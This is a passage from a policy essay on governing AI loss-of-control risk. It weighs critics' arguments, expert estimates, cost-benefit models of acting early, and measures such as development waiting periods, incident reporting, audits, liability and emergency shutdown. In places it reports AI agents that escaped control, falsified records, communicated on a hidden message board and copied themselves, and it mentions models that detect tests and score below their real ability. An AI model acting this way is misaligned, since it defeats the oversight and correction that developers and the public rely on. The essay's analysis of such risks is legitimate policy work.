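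Two months later, after the breach of Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still believe that additional money does more good when spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

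The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have prevented the breach, as they say, but a company with some of the best engineers in the world did not apply them properly. This weakens their case, because the argument from commercial pressure concerns whether companies will use limits, not whether limits can work. The idea that systems will earn trust step by step is weak for a similar reason. It assumes that good behaviour on minor tasks predicts good behaviour on major ones, which may not be true of a model that recognises when people are testing it.

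*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects the framework more broadly. It disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can be enough without alignment. The evidence so far on the speed of adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better for hospitals and banks than for software companies.

### Doubts about current methods

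Another group of critics thinks today's methods may never produce a system that could escape control for good. Narayanan argues that AI improves fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. Creativity is hard to test even in people, and he sees little sign in AI of the leaps between distant fields that have led to great discoveries. He therefore distinguishes two things a company might mean by recursive self-improvement. One is AI that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which researchers have automated in simpler forms for years. The other, which would be far harder, is AI that replaces the ideas of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI.

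The history of AI gives these doubts some support. *AI as Normal Technology* recalls that the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make major progress in two months. Since then, researchers have repeatedly built systems that passed a test they thought would require general intelligence, then found that it didn't. The field has also concentrated on fashionable ideas before, and it neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades.

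The critics' doubts are strongest against scenarios in which AI outdoes humanity at everything. But an AI system can be dangerous in one field without being creative in all of them. Breaking into a computer, for example, has a checkable result, since the agent either gets in or fails. People can also surrender control to much weaker systems than the critics have in mind. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Planning only for a slowdown would therefore rest on as bold a forecast as planning only for acceleration.

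### Present harms and established companies

Some critics object to the political effects of focusing on loss of control. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) argues that the dangers to worry about are cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure and a few companies using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, surveillance and growing inequality deserve far more attention than catastrophes.

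Who gains from a claim does not determine whether it is true. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the critics, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That argument is just as inconclusive. Many of the scientists who warn about loss of control have no model to sell, and some executives' warnings are also hard to explain by commercial interest. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to reconsider the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

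The complaint about established companies is much stronger against particular rules. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for a safety licence. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $40 billion, but four times the annual revenue of a start-up with $5 million. Legislators can avoid much of this unfairness by tying duties to the capability of a model or the size of its developer. They should also be suspicious when a large company asks for a rule that only large companies can afford.

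Parliaments and regulators have limited time, so attention to one danger can leave less for another. But the same work often helps with both. Hospitals and power companies that fix their weak software are better protected against both criminals and runaway AI agents. *AI as Normal Technology* itself makes this point about defences against misuse and misalignment.

The two sides would find it harder to agree on a policy for published models. Releasing model weights lets more people study the models and use them for defence, and it prevents a small group of companies from controlling the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that compromise is unlikely to work here, because the same openness would make a system that escaped control harder to contain. They favour openness for now, provided that governments prepare to change course.

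### Fear of unchecked state power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that governments will use the danger to expand their power. It argues that the US executive can keep a model off the market without meeting any fixed threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal. A president could punish a company for a model he considers too "woke" and call it a safety measure. The institute notes that Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that did not cooperate.

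Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, burdens people who have done no harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. The order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 arguably had all three. It responded to a reported weakness rather than an attack, deprived ordinary customers of a product, and came from a government department under existing powers.

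The essay also warns that such measures tend to expand. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, and competitors can match the leading models within months. To stop a dangerous ability from spreading, a government might therefore have to restrict published models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually research. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

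This history is a good reason to limit what governments can do, but it has little bearing on how likely AI systems are to escape control. It is also a reason to legislate early, because officials who have no suitable law when a crisis comes will use whatever emergency powers they can find, and those may contain no thresholds or right of appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write that policymakers who fail to strengthen society's defences by ordinary means may be forced into measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

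### How far experts disagree

Estimates of the danger range from about even odds to almost nothing, and they often measure different outcomes. Paul Christiano helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast as they can. He hopes they will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. According to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A takeover that left people alive would count towards Christiano's figure but not Hinton's.

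Surveys cover more people, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the respondents evidently did not have firm estimates. They were also experts in building AI rather than in forecasting its effects on society,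 and they answered three years before the incidents of 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid a chance of about 2 per cent of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty.

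The comparison supports research more strongly than it supports waiting. The astronomers had years to spare, and the asteroid's path did not depend on how long they took, but AI developers keep building and releasing more capable systems while researchers gather evidence. An official who decides to wait also cannot avoid the question of probability, because he is acting as if the danger were small enough to justify waiting, whether or not he names a figure.

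Even direct evidence has not resolved the disagreement. Christiano believes that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main difference was that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same event as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. The two sides disagree about whether later failures will also become visible before they are severe.

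*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, offers a third interpretation. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is almost unavoidable in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. Perrow concluded that some technologies with this property, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep.

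### Two dilemmas about timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a good example. When manufacturers began using them around 1930, another choice would have cost little, but nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, when a worldwide industry already relied on CFCs. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and replacing them took decades. The effort succeeded partly because manufacturers found substitutes. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can still correct after they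 discover a mistake.

In its discussion of the evidence dilemma, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues also warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. If a law requires a particular safety test, for instance, companies will build departments around it and regulators will train staff to check it. Both may then resist changing the test if it turns out to measure the wrong thing.

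Waiting to act is useful only if it brings better evidence. A few more years of experience with a technology usually make its dangers easier to judge, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. If governments wait a year, they might therefore know less about the newest models then than they know about today's models now.

### What a year's delay is worth

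Suppose a government can prevent a possible danger now for €10 billion. If it waits a year, it will know whether the danger is real. Prevention will then cost €30 billion if the danger is real and will be unnecessary if it isn't. If the danger is real and nobody prevents it, it will do €200 billion of harm.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. In billions of euros, acting now costs 10 in every case. Waiting costs 30 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs 30p. Waiting is therefore better when:

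30p < 10, or p < 1/3

This assumes that no harm can occur during the year. Suppose instead that a real danger has a 20 per cent chance of striking before the government acts. The average cost of waiting becomes:

p × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 30) = 64p

Adding a modest chance of early harm roughly halves the threshold, so waiting is now better only if p is below 10/64, or about 16 per cent.

Both calculations assume that a year of waiting settles the question and that early action works. The table relaxes each assumption in turn, and its last three rows keep the 20 per cent chance of early harm.

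| Assumption | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| No harm can occur during the year | 33% |
| A real danger has a 20% chance of striking during the year | 16% |
| After the year, officials recognise a real danger only half the time | 8% |
| Early action has only a 50% chance of working, and if it fails the government is back where it would have been by waiting | 31% |

Two concerns in the evidence dilemma affect the threshold for acting early. The prospect of still having poor evidence after a year of waiting lowers it, but doubt about whether the early measure works raises it. A government should therefore try to find out whether a proposed measure would work, as well as how great the danger is.

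The price of the measure matters even more. If early action cost €1 billion instead of €10 billion, the 16 per cent threshold would fall to 1.6 per cent. If it cost €40 billion, the threshold would rise to 62.5 per cent. An official who puts p at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent would both accept the €1 billion measure and reject the €40 billion one. They would disagree only about the €10 billion measure. This helps explain why people with very different views of AI can support the same modest rules. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI develops.

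Common Dreams reports a warning from Hinton that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The case for acting this year depends on delay making matters worse, because harm may occur in the meantime, because dependence on AI makes a remedy harder, or because governments lose the ability to understand the systems they are dealing with. A high probability of danger is not enough to justify such a deadline. If prevention were no harder next year and no harm could occur before then, waiting would be no worse than acting now, even if the danger were certain.

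### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The calculation above is a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs each outcome by its probability. The precautionary principle gives more weight to what could go wrong. Its mild form, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the example, where acting now can be right at a probability of only 16 per cent.

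Under a strict version, the government should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Acting now can cost at most €10 billion, and waiting can lead to €200 billion of harm, so the government should act now however small p is. If p were 0.1 per cent, waiting would cost an average of €64 million, and under the strict rule the government would spend more than 150 times that much to avoid it.

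The strict rule does have the advantage that nobody needs to estimate p. Critics who consider such estimates worthless cannot use cost-benefit analysis to show that waiting is better, because that analysis also requires p. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if their own assumptions were wrong. They also argue that restrictions on freedom need reasons that people with different views of AI could accept.

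A rule based only on worst outcomes also fails when acting has its own dangers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need for AI defences against other AI to be the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Suppose slowing down carries a 5 per cent chance of leaving a country without such defences and costing it €200 billion. This doubles the average cost of acting to €20 billion and raises the cost-benefit threshold from 16 to 31 per cent. But the worst outcome of acting is now a loss of €210 billion, compared with €200 billion for waiting, so the strict rule now favours waiting, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million. Pachocki does not think the need for defences excuses racing ahead. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in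 *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Cost-benefit analysis comes close to strict precaution when the possible harm is large enough. If the harm in the example were €20 trillion instead of €200 billion, waiting would be better only if p were below about 0.25 per cent. No sum of money is a sensible measure of human extinction, and some people would treat it as an infinite loss. Any policy that reduced the risk at all would then be worth any price, even if two such policies contradicted each other.

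Goldstein quotes the argument for precaution from Henry Kissinger's last book, that people cannot learn by trial and error when "there is but a single trial". The strength of this argument depends on whether that is true of AI. Developers had several trials with the agents that escaped in 2026, and engineers could fix what had gone wrong. For failures like these, a government can reasonably weigh benefits against drawbacks and correct its mistakes. Precaution is more appropriate for a step that might make correction impossible, such as letting an AI system build its successors without human involvement, or publishing the weights of a model that could keep itself running against its users' wishes.

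## Policy measures and the problem each one addresses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines US legislation on frontier AI that would slow the use of AI systems to build their own successors (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers have to slow down enough to proceed safely. His outline deals mainly with the pace of development. Other laws and proposals address opacity, commercial pressure or dependence, and a few prepare for an emergency.

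### Conditions for training a new model

Most rules for AI models apply when a company releases one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes that developers assess the risks earlier, when they start training a frontier model and again when their own staff start using it. A government agency or a government-licensed private tester would check the model. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. Models above certain levels of capability would also need safety and security measures appropriate to those levels.

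An agency that writes such a threshold has to name an ability, a test for it, a score and the protections that apply above that score. For example, a model that copies itself to other computers in more than half of its test runs might have to stay on machines without an internet connection. The test is the least reliable part, because a model may detect it and score below its actual ability. Assessing a model before training is harder still, because developers have to extrapolate from earlier models.

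The main drawback of an assessment is delay. If a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, an assessment that takes a month longer than planned costs the developer $1 billion, and customers get the model a month later.

The European Union comes closest to having such a rule. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Most leading developers have also signed the Code of Practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria. The European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 and can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but the Act gives it no explicit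 power to halt a training run.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. In June 2026 Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

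Amodei's most unusual proposal is a compulsory waiting period. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model in research to improve the next generation of models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the period. This would give researchers time to study the model before it influenced its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day trial of the idea exempts work on safety and security.

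A developer could carry on with its previous model in the meantime, so a 90-day wait would not delay the next model by 90 days. Let W be the length of the wait, and suppose the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did. In W days with the old model, researchers get as much done as they would in W/g days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by:

W(1 − 1/g)

The table assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait.

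| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is good because the wait would barely slow progress today, while AI is a modest help to developers, but would slow it a great deal once AI does most of the development work. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

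A 90-day wait may also be too short for a proper examination. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, about three weeks longer than 90 days.

Companies could avoid the waiting period by making each improvement small. If the rule applied only to models at least 20 per cent better than the last, five successive improvements of 10 per cent would produce a model 61 per cent better without triggering a wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The exemption for safety research is harder to police, because an experiment on how a model learns can make the next one both safer and more capable.

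### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a "concrete milestone" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). One of the measures would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token.

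If a model gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average loss is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model's perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for L, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know which abilities. He did not propose that range as the limit.

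Models ran out of test questions on METR's tasks, but this does not happen with perplexity. However, companies train on different data, so their perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured before that stage, so a company could respect the limit and still build a far more powerful agent. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

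OpenAI's chief scientist has not specified the milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but did not name a figure or an enforcer. Until developers agree on a figure and an enforcer, no outsider can tell whether a company has broken the rule.

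### How to verify that a developer has stopped

A developer that pauses its AI work has to convince its rivals that it has stopped. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely based on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors visited bases and counted missiles. AI is much harder to inspect, since a trained model is a file that staff can copy and store anywhere.

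A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could look for it in records of chip sales, electricity use and cloud computing. But they could not tell from outside whether a company was obeying a waiting period, because the company would legally own the model and could use it for other work. Only the company's internal records would show what the model had been doing.

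Inspectors with regular access might still deter cheating. If they have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation each quarter, a company's chance of hiding it for a year is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. That chance is too high if one violation could be catastrophic, but it may be low enough to deter a company that expects a heavy fine. A rival deciding whether to stop as well would want much quicker detection.

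### Rival states

A national waiting period does not bind developers abroad, so Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He would also block China's remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft.

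American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's estimate in Mathur. If a waiting period delayed each new generation of models by 45 days, an American developer that builds two generations a year would lose 90 days in the first year, about half of a six-month lead. A rival that never waited would catch up in about two years, unless export controls slowed it down.

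Amodei's estimate therefore supports a temporary wait better than a permanent one. It also leaves two of his aims in tension. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while denying it chips, but China has less reason to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

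### Disclosure and incident reports

Legislators have done most about opacity. The table compares three laws that make developers report serious incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
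| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The duty to follow the plan makes a company's promises legally binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to similar duties.

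The laws differ most in what counts as an incident. Under the EU's Code, developers report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. California counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, but it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. That category covers only deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have disputed whether the falsified records in the Hugging Face breach qualified.

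Reporting an incident takes little extra work, since a company that has investigated it already has most of the information. But developers decide whether an event is serious enough to report, so a regulator that receives no reports cannot tell whether a company is safe or has a high threshold for reporting. EU duties also apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so they may not cover a model used only internally.

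### State laws and federal preemption

The US Congress may override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would set national rules, varying with the developer's size, on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing duties in the same areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand.

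An earlier House draft proposed a three-year suspension of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed such a freeze. In February, the White House told Utah's senators that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports within 15 days was "unfixable". A Utah House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

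A single national law would spare developers from reporting the same event to several states under different definitions. But Congress has not yet passed one, and a weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is easy to check but will become outdated. If the computation needed to get the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years and will no longer be covered.

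### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Disclosure helps only if the information is true. An auditor can check a risk report against internal records, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence matters. Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors have a harder job because they have no agreed quantity like smoke to measure, but a government could assign and pay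 them in the same way.

Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that the proposals so far would constrain companies. He asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and he thinks a company could satisfy the rules with a report that reveals little.

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They can read internal discussions, watch tests as they happen and notice what a report leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them, and Anthropic has begun working with some. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who work beside the same colleagues for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk but make the companies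 more worried about leaks.

A binding rule on outside evaluators would have to specify which records they may see, who can dismiss them and whom they may warn. An evaluator who can report only to the company's managers adds little to what the company's own safety staff already do.

### Making carelessness expensive

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that it won't be caught. If skipping a safety test saves $50 million and the regulator detects one such case in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million. At the same detection rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters only violations that save less than $250,000. Anthropic's computing agreement with SpaceXAI will cost it $1 million about every 14 minutes at full capacity. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of $60 billion could face a fine of $1.8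 billion.

Liability works without a regulator because victims bring the case. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But the rules cover only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

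In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so that a developer that obeyed every safety rule would still have to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee. Liability is inadequate for harm that exceeds a company's assets.

Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap. Suppose a law requires $20 billion of cover, and a developer has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing at least that much harm. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.3 per cent, the expected payout falls to $60 million, so the insurer can reduce the annual premium by up to $40 million. The lower premium rewards the developer for being careful, even if an accident would have bankrupted it without insurance.

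American nuclear operators already have to buy roughly $500 million of insurance for each site and, after a serious accident, contribute to a joint fund worth about $16 billion. The fund gives each company a reason to watch the others. But insurers can price a reactor's risk using decades of records, whereas frontier models may be obsolete within a year. Premiums based on guesses could overcharge careful developers and undercharge reckless ones. None of the laws discussed here requires AI developers to buy such insurance.

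Whistleblower protection costs much less. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not qualify. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act. These rules help when someone inside a company recognises a danger and managers ignore it. They would have done little about Anthropic's April breach, because nobody there had noticed it.

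### Keeping an alternative ready

The most developed rules on dependence come from finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For services that support important functions, firms must write and test an exit plan for moving the work elsewhere without interrupting it. They must also consider whether they depend too much on one supplier.

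DORA also covers some suppliers. European supervisors designate those that are critical to the financial system, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier does not cooperate, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025 over suppliers that the Treasury designates.

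An exit plan helps a bank during an outage, and a bank that has practised leaving a supplier can also switch off a suspect model sooner. But the rules do not ensure that the replacement is free of the same flaw, and they do not apply to a tax office or a hospital. EU rules on cloud services apply more widely and will abolish charges for switching supplier from January 2027. They make it cheaper to move data but do not cover the cost of testing a new model on the customer's work.

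Legislators have paid much less attention to people's skills. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems will require that a person can stop such a system, but not that the organisation can keep working without it. A ministry could therefore comply by having a stop button, even if it depended on the system too much to use it.

A law on fallback capacity could require organisations to do some of their work without AI at regular intervals and record the results. If an AI system for processing benefits claims saves a ministry €200 million a year, having staff process claims by hand on one working day in 20 would cost about €10 million of those savings. If this practice reduces the damage from a long interruption by €1 billion, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an interruption exceeds 1 per cent. Organisations would also learn how much work their staff can do without AI,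 which few of them know.

The measure is vulnerable to cuts because budget officials can see the €10 million cost every year and may never see the benefit. A minimum number of trained staff would be easier to defend if an inspector had to approve any reduction.

### Preparing for an emergency

Prevention may fail, so governments also need a plan for an AI system that people can no longer control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides such a plan into detection, escalation and containment, and finds gaps at each stage.

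Detecting loss of control depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, common criteria for detecting it and better tracking of computing resources. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to set up channels for whistleblowers.

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board in June. A rule that any unauthorised communication between agents stops a test until a senior manager has reviewed it might therefore have prevented the July breach. Such rules produce false alarms, so Somani and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse them. Rehearsals let managers learn how disruptive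 a stop is before they have to order a real one.

Containment is the hardest stage, because ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough and an AI system may have gained control of many resources before anyone notices. If an agent's copies doubled every six hours, there would be 256 after two days and, if it found enough computers, there could be more than a million after five. A five-day reporting deadline is reasonable for learning from an incident but far too long for stopping one like this.

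A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a law could define in advance when officials may act, which the export controls used in June 2026 did not. But an order works only on copies a company still runs, not on published weights or escaped copies. Officials would also need to know beforehand which hospitals, banks and public services rely on the model, because shutting it down could otherwise cause another emergency.

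### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

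The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

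These promises address failures that have already happened. For example, a board committee that received independent reports might have asked OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board. But the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what to ask, as the factories in Gujarat did.

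The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first draft to law. Companies can also improve a voluntary standard without waiting for a parliament, and legislators can later adopt the parts that work. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

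A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law binds all developers, including the least careful. Parliaments can postpone laws and regulators can fail to enforce them, but a company cannot repeal one on its own.

The Cato Institute doubts that such agreements are voluntary. It argues that companies may feel forced to sign if the government can threaten them with undisclosed sanctions, and notes that nobody has said which agency will judge whether they keep their promises. If that is right, companies are not free to refuse the accord, and the public still has no rule it can enforce.

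### International negotiations

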